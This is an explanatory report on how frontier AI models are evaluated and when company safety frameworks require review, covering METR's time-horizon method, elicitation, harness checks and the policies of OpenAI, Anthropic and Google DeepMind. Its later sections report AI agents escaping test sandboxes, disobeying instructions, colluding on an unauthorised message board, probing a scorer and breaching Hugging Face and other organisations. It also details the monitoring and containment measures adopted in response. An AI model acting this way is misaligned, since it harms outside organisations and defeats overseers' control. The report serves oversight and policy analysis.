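To calculate a horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's results on about 230 tasks, most of which the model has attempted around eight times. The curve gives the probability p that the model completes a task that takes a person time t:

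p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The code is supposed to choose the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

Until 3 March the code also applied a penalty that grew with the square of β. Statisticians often use such penalties, known as regularisation, to keep a curve from fitting random noise, but this one made every curve slightly too flat. METR's suite has few tasks long enough to challenge a strong model, so the easier tasks largely determine where that model's curve starts to fall. A flatter curve then drops to 50% at a longer task length.

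If a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks and β is 1, the formula gives a horizon of 8 hours. If the penalty reduces β to 0.9 and the curve still passes through the same point, the horizon becomes 9.3 hours. Correcting the mistake would therefore lower the model's reported horizon by 14%. For weak models, the penalty tended to lower the reported horizon instead, because most tasks were longer than their horizons.

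An error of this size matters if a safety decision depends on a cut-off. Suppose a company had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above ten hours. A model measured at 11 hours before the correction could have dropped to 8.8 hours afterwards, and so no longer required the safeguards, even though the model itself hadn't changed. METR's post doesn't report that the mistake altered a real safety decision, and the correction is small compared with the uncertainty METR had already acknowledged. Its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, mainly because the results depend so much on which tasks are in the suite.

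Other defensible choices could have changed the results more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks. Most of that difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

METR also recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, which flattened the fitted curve. Without those failures, the curve fell more steeply and reached a 50% success rate at a shorter task length. A reviewer who saw only the final number would have concluded that the better record came from a weaker model.

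The task lengths are also uncertain. When METR (2026) expanded the suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. In a note METR (2026) published that month, one of the original study's main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR cares about were also getting harder to measure.

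### Which configuration a review should test

One approach is to test the product as customers receive it, with its refusals, filters and usage limits in place. This is the best guide to what an ordinary user will encounter. It would also reveal that company B's agent sometimes deletes the wrong files. But a low score on a dangerous task is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or a filter may have hidden it. A filter that stopped the testers may not stop a more persistent attacker.

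The other approach is to build the strongest setup that an attacker could plausibly have. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out the most a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on severe risks, OpenAI does this by using the most capable system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses test questions on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, it may also fine-tune the model, as it did with gpt-oss.

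OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. If A followed this policy and M solved 30% of the hacking tasks in A's best setup, A would conclude that attackers could reach at least 30%, and perhaps much more with a better scaffold. OpenAI's policy is to monitor new techniques and reassess its tests "as needed". The policy doesn't specify how far above the measured score OpenAI should assume the real limit to be.

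OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises its safety policy for regulators in the EU and California, repeats the lower-bound rule and calls for "appropriate safety margins", again without giving a number. It says that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. This is a sensible use of a lower bound, but it leaves OpenAI to decide how much doubt justifies doing so.

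The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice combines the two approaches. Companies that sign the code agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include fine-tuning, better prompts, scaffolds, tools and more computing time. Their elicitation has to match both what relevant attackers could realistically do and how the companies expect people to use the model, including the scaffolds and tools. To match attackers, A would have to remove M's refusals and fine-tune its weights. To match expected use, A would have to test M with a browser and a code interpreter if it expects companies like B to add them.

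A complete review needs tests both with and without safeguards, reported separately. If a thorough test without safeguards finds little dangerous ability, the safeguards matter less. If it finds a lot, the reviewer has to test the safeguards too, because the score doesn't measure how well they work. For M, the result without safeguards deserves more weight, since downloaded copies run without A's filters. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, a filter can be effective, although a thief who stole the weights could run the model without it.

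OpenAI's *Path to Astra* follows this division. It says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", and then describes the safeguards for release. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so its September 2026 report showed what the model might do if those classifiers were absent or failed, but not how often the public product would do it.

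Companies don't always make the configuration this clear. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares how often two models went beyond the target they were allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", and Astra in 0%. The comparison doesn't specify whether Astra was also running without those safeguards. If it was, the result is evidence that Astra behaves better, but if it wasn't, the safeguards could account for some or all of the difference.

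### Checking the harness itself

OpenAI's framework calls for more intensive investigations, such as work with outside experts, partly to validate the results of automated tests. The internal group that advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold can also consider the "methodological robustness" of the evidence. But the framework's rules for measuring capabilities don't require OpenAI to validate the harness software, record which version produced a result or repeat a test after correcting the code. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so these rules may change.

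The EU code comes closer to such a requirement. Signatories agree that their evaluations will be internally valid (the result reflects the model rather than a fault in the test), externally valid (the result carries over to real use) and reproducible (someone who repeats the work gets much the same result). A company would struggle to meet the last condition if it hadn't kept the harness, settings and analysis code it used. A rule that named those items would still be easier to enforce, because an inspector could ask for them.

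Evaluators have developed some of these habits on their own. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* identifies the two harnesses behind its results, and the organisation publishes its testing code and policy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* numbers the versions of its method and links to the analysis code and raw data. However, METR kept the number 1.1 when it corrected the penalty in March. A figure attributed to "Time Horizon 1.1" could therefore be the value from before or after the correction, and a reader would need the date or the exact code version to know which.

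A useful record for Model M would fit on one page. It would list the checkpoint, the active safeguards, the scaffold and task versions, the tools, the token and attempt limits, how refusals and cheating were handled, and the version of the analysis code. Company A could keep the details of dangerous tasks private and still give company B the comparison it needs.

Someone has to check the records to find mistakes. OpenAI found the memory problem in ARC-AGI-3 by reading what its model had done, and A could do the same with a sample of M's failures. A could also run the harness on a few tasks that M is known to be able to solve. If M fails those, the harness is probably the cause. To test the analysis code, A could make up results for an imaginary model with a known horizon and check that the code recovers that horizon.

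Outside evaluators often have little time to try several scaffolds, and even less to audit the developer's own harness. METR (2026), for example, based its capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks and ten business days of access, and described the evaluation as preliminary.

A more thorough arrangement began in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors can receive source code and evaluation data where their work requires it, so Transluce could check the software that produces a score as well as the score itself. However, the arrangement is voluntary,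 and OpenAI has agreed only to a first phase.

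## When company safety frameworks require a new review

For the most capable models, the decision to run a test usually depends on a safety framework that the developer wrote for itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluation timelines among the features these policies share, with tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. The policies differ in what triggers a new review, which can be a new deployment, a scheduled date or a rise in capability. The choice of trigger affects whether anyone reviews a changed version of Model M.

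### What OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI sets a High threshold, where a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical threshold, where it could open a new route. A Capabilities Report records how a model did on the tests, and a Safeguards Report explains how OpenAI plans to limit the risk.

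OpenAI applies the framework to "any new or updated deployment" that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. The review therefore covers a deployment, meaning a particular way of using a model, so the same weights can need a second review if OpenAI deploys them differently. Section 3.2 gives four examples.

OpenAI's simplest trigger for a review is a plan to release a frontier model externally, and it applies without any estimate of a gain in capability. OpenAI gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models and doesn't tie the term to an amount of compute.

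The framework also covers any agentic system that substantially raises the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. A scaffold can greatly improve a model's performance without changing its weights. Google's AI co-mathematician, for example, more than doubled Gemini's score on hard maths problems. A comparable jump in hacking skill from an OpenAI scaffold would call for a review. This provision wouldn't cover an agent that has permission to delete customers' files but is no more capable than existing agents.

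Another example is a significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features. The change counts if it makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable. Suppose developer A first offered M through an online service with an output filter, then published the weights a year later. The filter wouldn't protect downloaded copies, so the Safeguards Report would be out of date on the day of the release. The Capabilities Report might be too, because attackers could then fine-tune M.

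Finally, OpenAI includes incremental updates and distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is the hardest example to apply, because someone has to test a model before knowing whether it qualifies.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of version 2, approves of how widely the framework applies but criticizes its standards for safeguards as too vague to bind the company.

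The scope covers a wide range of models but only a narrow range of harms. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm from a medical model that gave dangerous drug doses to 40 patients would fall far below that threshold.

### Derived models and doubtful cases

A footnote to section 3.2 covers versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises from another model. (Quantising stores a model's weights with less precision so that it takes less computing power to run.) If OpenAI has already determined that the original doesn't cross a High threshold, the derived version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly.

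OpenAI's exemption is easier to defend than the EU's one-third criterion because it depends on what the original model could do. The one-third criterion exempts small modifications of M as well as small modifications of a harmless model. Fine-tuning on a few examples can remove a model's refusals, but an attacker gains little from this if the model has little dangerous ability. OpenAI's own attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous supports the idea that ordinary fine-tuning adds only limited skill to such a model.

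For the same reason, the footnote doesn't exempt a version derived from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, though an existing Safeguards Report might still cover that version. The footnote concerns only models that OpenAI derives. If a customer fine-tunes a model, the framework applies to OpenAI's decision to allow fine-tuning, and the customer's copy may get no separate review.

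When it isn't clear whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, makes the final decision. The group has less authority over safeguards, where it makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides. The critique doubts that the group would win a dispute and suggests assuming that OpenAI will do "whatever leadership wants".

OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and to publish the scope of its testing for major deployments. Its disclosure rules don't require it to publish a list of the versions it decided not to cover. As with New York's missing bias audits, outsiders who find no report on a model can't tell whether OpenAI broke its policy or decided the policy didn't apply.

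### The missing third version

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model reached it. Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI designated it as Critical under the existing framework on 1 September 2026 and set out the safeguards in the announcement.

OpenAI had said two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework, and Constantin reported that outside organisations would take part. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* announced work on a framework for safety documentation during training. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to version 2 by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text remains the public standard.

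### A scope that follows the law

OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it complies with laws in California and the EU. The company says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The newer document uses legal definitions to set its scope, covering frontier models under California's SB 53, which sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, and general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act. If A adopted the same scope, M, at 3×10^25 FLOP, would meet only the European definition. But the document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

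For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI promises to reassess the risk and update its model report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". Its three examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new use or integration into OpenAI's systems that materially increases risk, and a serious incident.

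To use this rule, a company has to know what its original conclusion depended on. OpenAI says it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might stop holding. Company A could do the same for M in a sentence or two, such as by stating that its conclusion assumes no browser and no more than ten attempts at a task. Company B could then see that its agent breaks both conditions. Without such a record, people may argue for weeks about whether a change is material.

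OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice.

The one-month exception saves work on a report that a newer one will soon replace. The case for it is weaker if the new model is late, or if customers keep using the old model for a year.

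### The "similarly safe or safer" test

Appendix 2.2 of the code's safety and security chapter lets a company compare a model with a reference model whose risks it already has good grounds to consider acceptable, normally because the reference has been through the full assessment. The company makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. The model passes if it meets three conditions:

1. The company doesn't foresee a materially different way for the harm to come about.
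2. The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The company may disregard a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference that could foreseeably raise the risk, whether in architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, safeguards or "affordances" (what the model's access and tools let it do), and has no other reason to think the risk has risen.

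If a model passes, its developer can skip both the six-monthly update and the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise calls for.

The test requires more than comparing benchmark scores. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code might make it no better at hacking but far more willing to do harm, and a company that knew this couldn't pass the model on its benchmark results. But the test covers only differences the company knows about, so a company that measured only hacking skill could honestly report no known change in behaviour.

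### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model sold with different levels of safeguards, and Fable's are stricter. Sun and colleagues define a model by its weights and architecture alone, so under their definition there is only one model to review. For customers, they are two different products, because the same request can succeed with one and fail with the other.

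If Anthropic moves a customer from Fable to Mythos, no training takes place, so the switch would not count as a modification under the EU's compute criterion. OpenAI's rule on deployment conditions would handle the switch better, because a Safeguards Report written for Fable wouldn't describe Mythos. One Capabilities Report could cover both if the testers had measured the model without its safeguards.

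The result of the code's test depends on which product is the reference. Fable should pass when Mythos is the reference, because it has the same weights and routes to harm and differs only in its extra protection. If Fable is the reference, Mythos fails because it lacks those safeguards, even if every capability score matches. A company therefore saves work by reviewing the less protected version first. For M, this means A should start with the copy that anyone can download and run without a filter.

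### Anthropic's old trigger and its Risk Reports

Anthropic used to define its trigger for a new review more precisely. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy at that time called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last model assessed this way. Anthropic counted a model as notably more capable after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements.

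Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training method. If A trained a successor to M with twice the compute and a method twice as efficient, effective compute would rise fourfold and trigger an assessment.

The choice of baseline also mattered. Suppose A released a series of models, each with 1.4 times the effective compute of the one before. The fourth would have 3.8 times the effective compute of the last model that A had fully assessed, and the fifth 5.4 times, so the fifth would need an assessment. If A compared each model only with its predecessor, none would ever trigger one. OpenAI doesn't specify a baseline for judging whether an incremental update has brought a significant increase. Its general rule gives some protection because the rule also depends on whether the model might reach a fixed threshold.

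The six-month limit covered improvements that are hard to express as compute, including better scaffolds. It was based on elapsed time, so it needed no measurement. But six months is a long time to wait before reviewing a gain like the one Land got from his puzzle-solving system, which required no training.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around periodic Risk Reports. Version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 2 April and includes rules on the reports' scope, timing and outside review. In its notes on that version, Anthropic described the changes from version 3.0, including a clearer definition of the threshold for AI research and development, as minor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes later updates to two of the policy's capability thresholds and to the reports' coverage dates.

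The August report assesses several models together, including Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic calls Model 2, and also addresses unreleased models. Safeguards that these models share, such as monitoring of internal use, need only one assessment. Anthropic can also keep publishing reports with coverage dates when releases stop, which is useful now that it has paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. But a version introduced just after a coverage date may have to wait for the next report. System cards, which Anthropic publishes for individual models, fill part of that gap.

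According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent third party also reviews a Risk Report if the model is "highly capable" (which GovAI calls a very high bar) and Anthropic deems the report "significantly redacted". Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if the company bases a decision to proceed partly on marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what already exists.

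Google DeepMind has moved away from numerical triggers too. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the third version, from September 2025, Google assesses a new frontier model for its first external deployment, and assesses a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Google also uses early-warning tests, with alert levels meant to trigger before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The newer rule can cover changes that compute figures miss, but Google decides what is material.

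### The hospital variant and company B's agent

Each of these policies applies only to the company that wrote it, so none binds the hospital supplier or company B. The table compares the policies by assuming that A adopts each in turn and has already judged M to be at the High level for cybersecurity. It shows what happens under each policy if A itself makes the medical variant or the agent.

| Policy or test | Medical variant made by A | Agent made by A |
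|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Review if it might reach a threshold whose risks M's Safeguards Report doesn't address; no footnote exemption, since M is at High | Review if it substantially raises the capability frontier, or if M's existing reports no longer fit |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Reassessment if the changes materially undermine the case for accepting M's risks | The same, for example because the integration materially increases risk |
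| EU code's "similarly safe or safer" test, with M as the reference | Fails if it has materially higher scores on relevant benchmarks or is known to refuse less in a way that raises risk | Applies to the model inside; fails if the new tools could foreseeably raise the risk |
| Anthropic's former trigger | Compute far too small; counts towards six months of improvements | No added training compute; counts towards six months of improvements |
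| Google DeepMind's third version | New assessment if performance rises materially | New assessment if the tools bring meaningful new capabilities |

Anthropic's Risk Reports don't fit neatly into the table because each covers a group of models at a given date. A would include the variant in its next report if the variant was in scope, and would discuss the agent if it affected M's risks.

If the supplier and B make the same two artefacts themselves, A has no deployment of its own to review, but it can review M earlier, when it decides to publish the weights. Under OpenAI's approach, A would fine-tune M and give it a strong scaffold at that stage, which could reveal how much a medical variant or a browsing agent might help an attacker. Bad advice about drug doses mostly does too little harm to fall within these frameworks, even when A makes the variant.

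### Testing before deciding whether to test

Several of these triggers are partly circular. A company reviews an update if it has made the model significantly more capable, but the company would need the review to measure that gain. A company that expects nothing unusual from a fine-tune has no reason to review it, and Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no method that can bound the effect of fine-tuning in advance.

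The companies first run tests that need few resources. OpenAI's "scalable evaluations" are automated, and the company decides beforehand what score would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and can conclude that the model is below the threshold, treat the threshold as crossed, or order a "deep dive", which might involve outside experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that testing has to keep up with more frequent improvements, because reasoning techniques can improve models sometimes without a major training run.

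This could solve much of A's queueing problem. Suppose 100 of the 300 items in A's queue contain some version of M, and automated tests clear 80 of them. A can finish 30 full reviews a year, so it could review the remaining 20 within a year.

OpenAI's framework requires scalable evaluations only for covered models, so if OpenAI has already decided that an update isn't covered, it doesn't have to run even these less intensive tests. The Frontier Governance Framework comes closer to a solution, but OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risk has changed. The EU code is firmer, because a company can't claim that a model is similarly safe or safer without benchmark scores.

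A low score on the cheap tests is hard to interpret. OpenAI says that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but it also treats the capability it finds in a one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do. The critic of version 2 points out that testing is meant to find an upper bound. The critic would get one by adding a safety buffer to the test result, as Davidson and colleagues also suggested, and complains that version 2 doesn't mention such a buffer.

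On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a common industry standard under which developers would show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing agreed thresholds. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would define these thresholds using perplexity, which takes very little compute to measure, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

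InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is hard partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same overall probability to a passage, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of 8^(250/200), or about 13.5, although neither predicts the passage better.

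Perplexity would also not reflect company B's work, because B's agent runs on M's weights and M's perplexity on a fixed text is the same with or without a browser and a code interpreter. A fine-tune that removes refusals might hardly change perplexity either. OpenAI would have to detect both changes through its "other evaluations".

A company can also act on a forecast instead of waiting for a measurement. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes how Anthropic did this with a threshold that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. In a filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on its general pace of progress and the abilities it expected future models to have, not on measurements of existing ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider that model to have met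 the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

Outsiders can't check a forecast as easily as a test score, but they have less reason to distrust a forecast when it brings a threshold forward than when it excuses a company from a review. Forecasts are also more practical for a company's main line of models than for its many small variants. For the variants, A could run a short automated test whenever it changed the weights, scaffold or safeguards, before anyone decided whether the new version was covered. The test would need to cover refusals and other behaviour as well as dangerous skills, since a small fine-tune is more likely to change which requests M will carry out than to change its knowledge.

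## Internal models, training runs and test environments

A short automated test can help developer A decide which versions of Model M need a fuller review, but A has to run a version to test it. A version with tools can do damage during that test, or earlier, during training. A review at release comes too late to prevent that damage, and it never happens if A builds a model only for research.

OpenAI ran into this problem with an unreleased model trained for long tasks. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly on GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited use by its own staff exposed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured.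 OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access. A release review that relied on the earlier tests could have missed these failures.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that such incidents are like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. Internal models also pose a less visible risk. They write much of the code developers use to build the next models, so a model could corrupt the experiments behind its successor, and the people reviewing that successor for release would rely on the corrupted results.

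### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. In its first account of what followed, OpenAI (2026) says two models were involved: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. According to OpenAI's later technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, only a small number of staff used the prototype, for internal research, and its training was meant to improve persistence and collaboration between agents.

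OpenAI wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so it reduced their refusals and left its production classifiers off. It didn't give them direct internet access, but the agents got out of the test environment, broke into Hugging Face and took test solutions from its production database. They also got into four accounts on four other services. They used two of the accounts in the attack and only read data from the other two. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

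Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had initially described the agents as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, whereas METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. On either account, they attacked another company because of a test that OpenAI had set them.

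OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and hadn't monitored all training and inference (running a trained model) that involved tools. An evaluation of a research prototype could therefore go unmonitored even though its agents had the tools and skills to attack a real company.

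Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Wider monitoring would have helped only if OpenAI had responded to the alerts.

OpenAI concludes in its technical report on the incident that its production safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe. It also replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. However, the replay is a fairly easy test because OpenAI built the system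 after studying this attack.

### Whether OpenAI's framework covered the prototype

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework ties most reviews to deployments, but it also covers significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. This arguably included the prototype, since employees were already using it for research and it was more capable than Sol. The framework also requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans", so it applies to more than releases. In July, OpenAI said it would take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group under the framework.

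The argument against coverage is that OpenAI was running a test, and tests normally come before any decision to deploy. A few researchers using a prototype may not amount to a deployment. OpenAI hadn't designated the prototype as Critical, so the rule on development didn't apply. At the High level, the framework's cybersecurity table, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*, requires safeguards against misuse for external deployment and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The prototype had no external users and few internal ones.

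The same table requires security controls at the High level without mentioning deployment. If the prototype was at that level, OpenAI had to secure it whether or not the test counted as a deployment. Whether it also needed safeguards against misalignment depends on what "large-scale" means. The test was large if measured by the 1,200 agents running at once rather than by the handful of employees, and the number of agents is a better guide to the damage they could do.

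So the framework probably covered the prototype in part, and left OpenAI room to conclude that this test needed no safeguards against the agents themselves. OpenAI seems to have recognised the gap, because in August it said it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

### When the test causes the harm

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models, one of them internal, had reached three outside organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos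 5, ran on 15 systems.

ITPro traces the misconfigurations behind incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models. (OpenAI describes the Hugging Face test as internal, so it is probably a separate case.) When several developers use the same evaluator, one mistake in its test environments can affect all of them. A developer that reviews only its own model won't find the mistake, because the evaluator controls the network the model runs on.

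The UK AI Security Institute had trouble with one of its own tests. OpenAI says the institute put agents on simulated networks and told them which systems they could attack and which were out of scope. It switched off the models' cyber classifiers to measure their underlying ability. It also allowed live internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would, but they had permission to attack only the simulated networks. OpenAI lists 19 events from the evaluation, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models.

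Both choices made the test more realistic, but a realistic test can harm outsiders if an agent ignores or misunderstands its instructions. An evaluator can keep much of the realism by copying the necessary tools onto the simulated network in advance, so the agents never need a live connection.

Developer A's evaluation harness therefore needs its own review, even though it contains no AI model. The review should check which real systems an agent could reach from the test, who monitors the test and how quickly they can stop it. A should ask the same questions of any outside evaluator before handing over M.

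### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

In a post on 18 August, OpenAI described a new requirement to monitor all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. It had extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools after determining on 7 August that the model might be at the Critical level. According to OpenAI, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

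OpenAI said in a policy post that it also added a mandatory check of Astra's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before broader internal deployment. Employees therefore have to wait for this review before using Astra for everyday work. Previously, the review would have been tied more closely to release.

On 20 September, the isolation failed again, and a model in training got limited access to the live internet. Business Today reports that this time the new monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, says that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order.

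On 28 September, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training and fine-tuning as development.

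In a safety case for training M, A might claim that the run won't damage any outside system because M can't reach the internet, monitors would catch an escape and staff could stop M in time. A would need evidence for each part. It could test the first by having another strong model try to break out, and the other two by running drills and timing the response. A reviewer could then challenge the weakest part. For example, if an escaped agent could do serious damage in five minutes, a monitor that takes 15 minutes to raise an alert would be too slow to support the claim.

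The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what OpenAI wants such documentation to cover. Developers would check their training data for tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit the test environment and keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity. They would also withhold a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide that reasoning from monitors. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, though, and don't cover internal or external deployment.

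OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be confident of the model's behaviour, and it conducts frontier training without live internet access. During internal deployment, employees can connect a model to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT Home, so safety depends more on the model's own behaviour.

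This is a large improvement on a review at release, but a review between stages wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the prototype was still in research. Preventing an attack at that stage depends on the stage's own rules on internet access and monitoring. OpenAI also says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions about whether the protections are sufficient.

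thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI as saying that its first embedded assessments by outsiders will focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to check, among other things, whether any model has tried to subvert its safeguards during internal use. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

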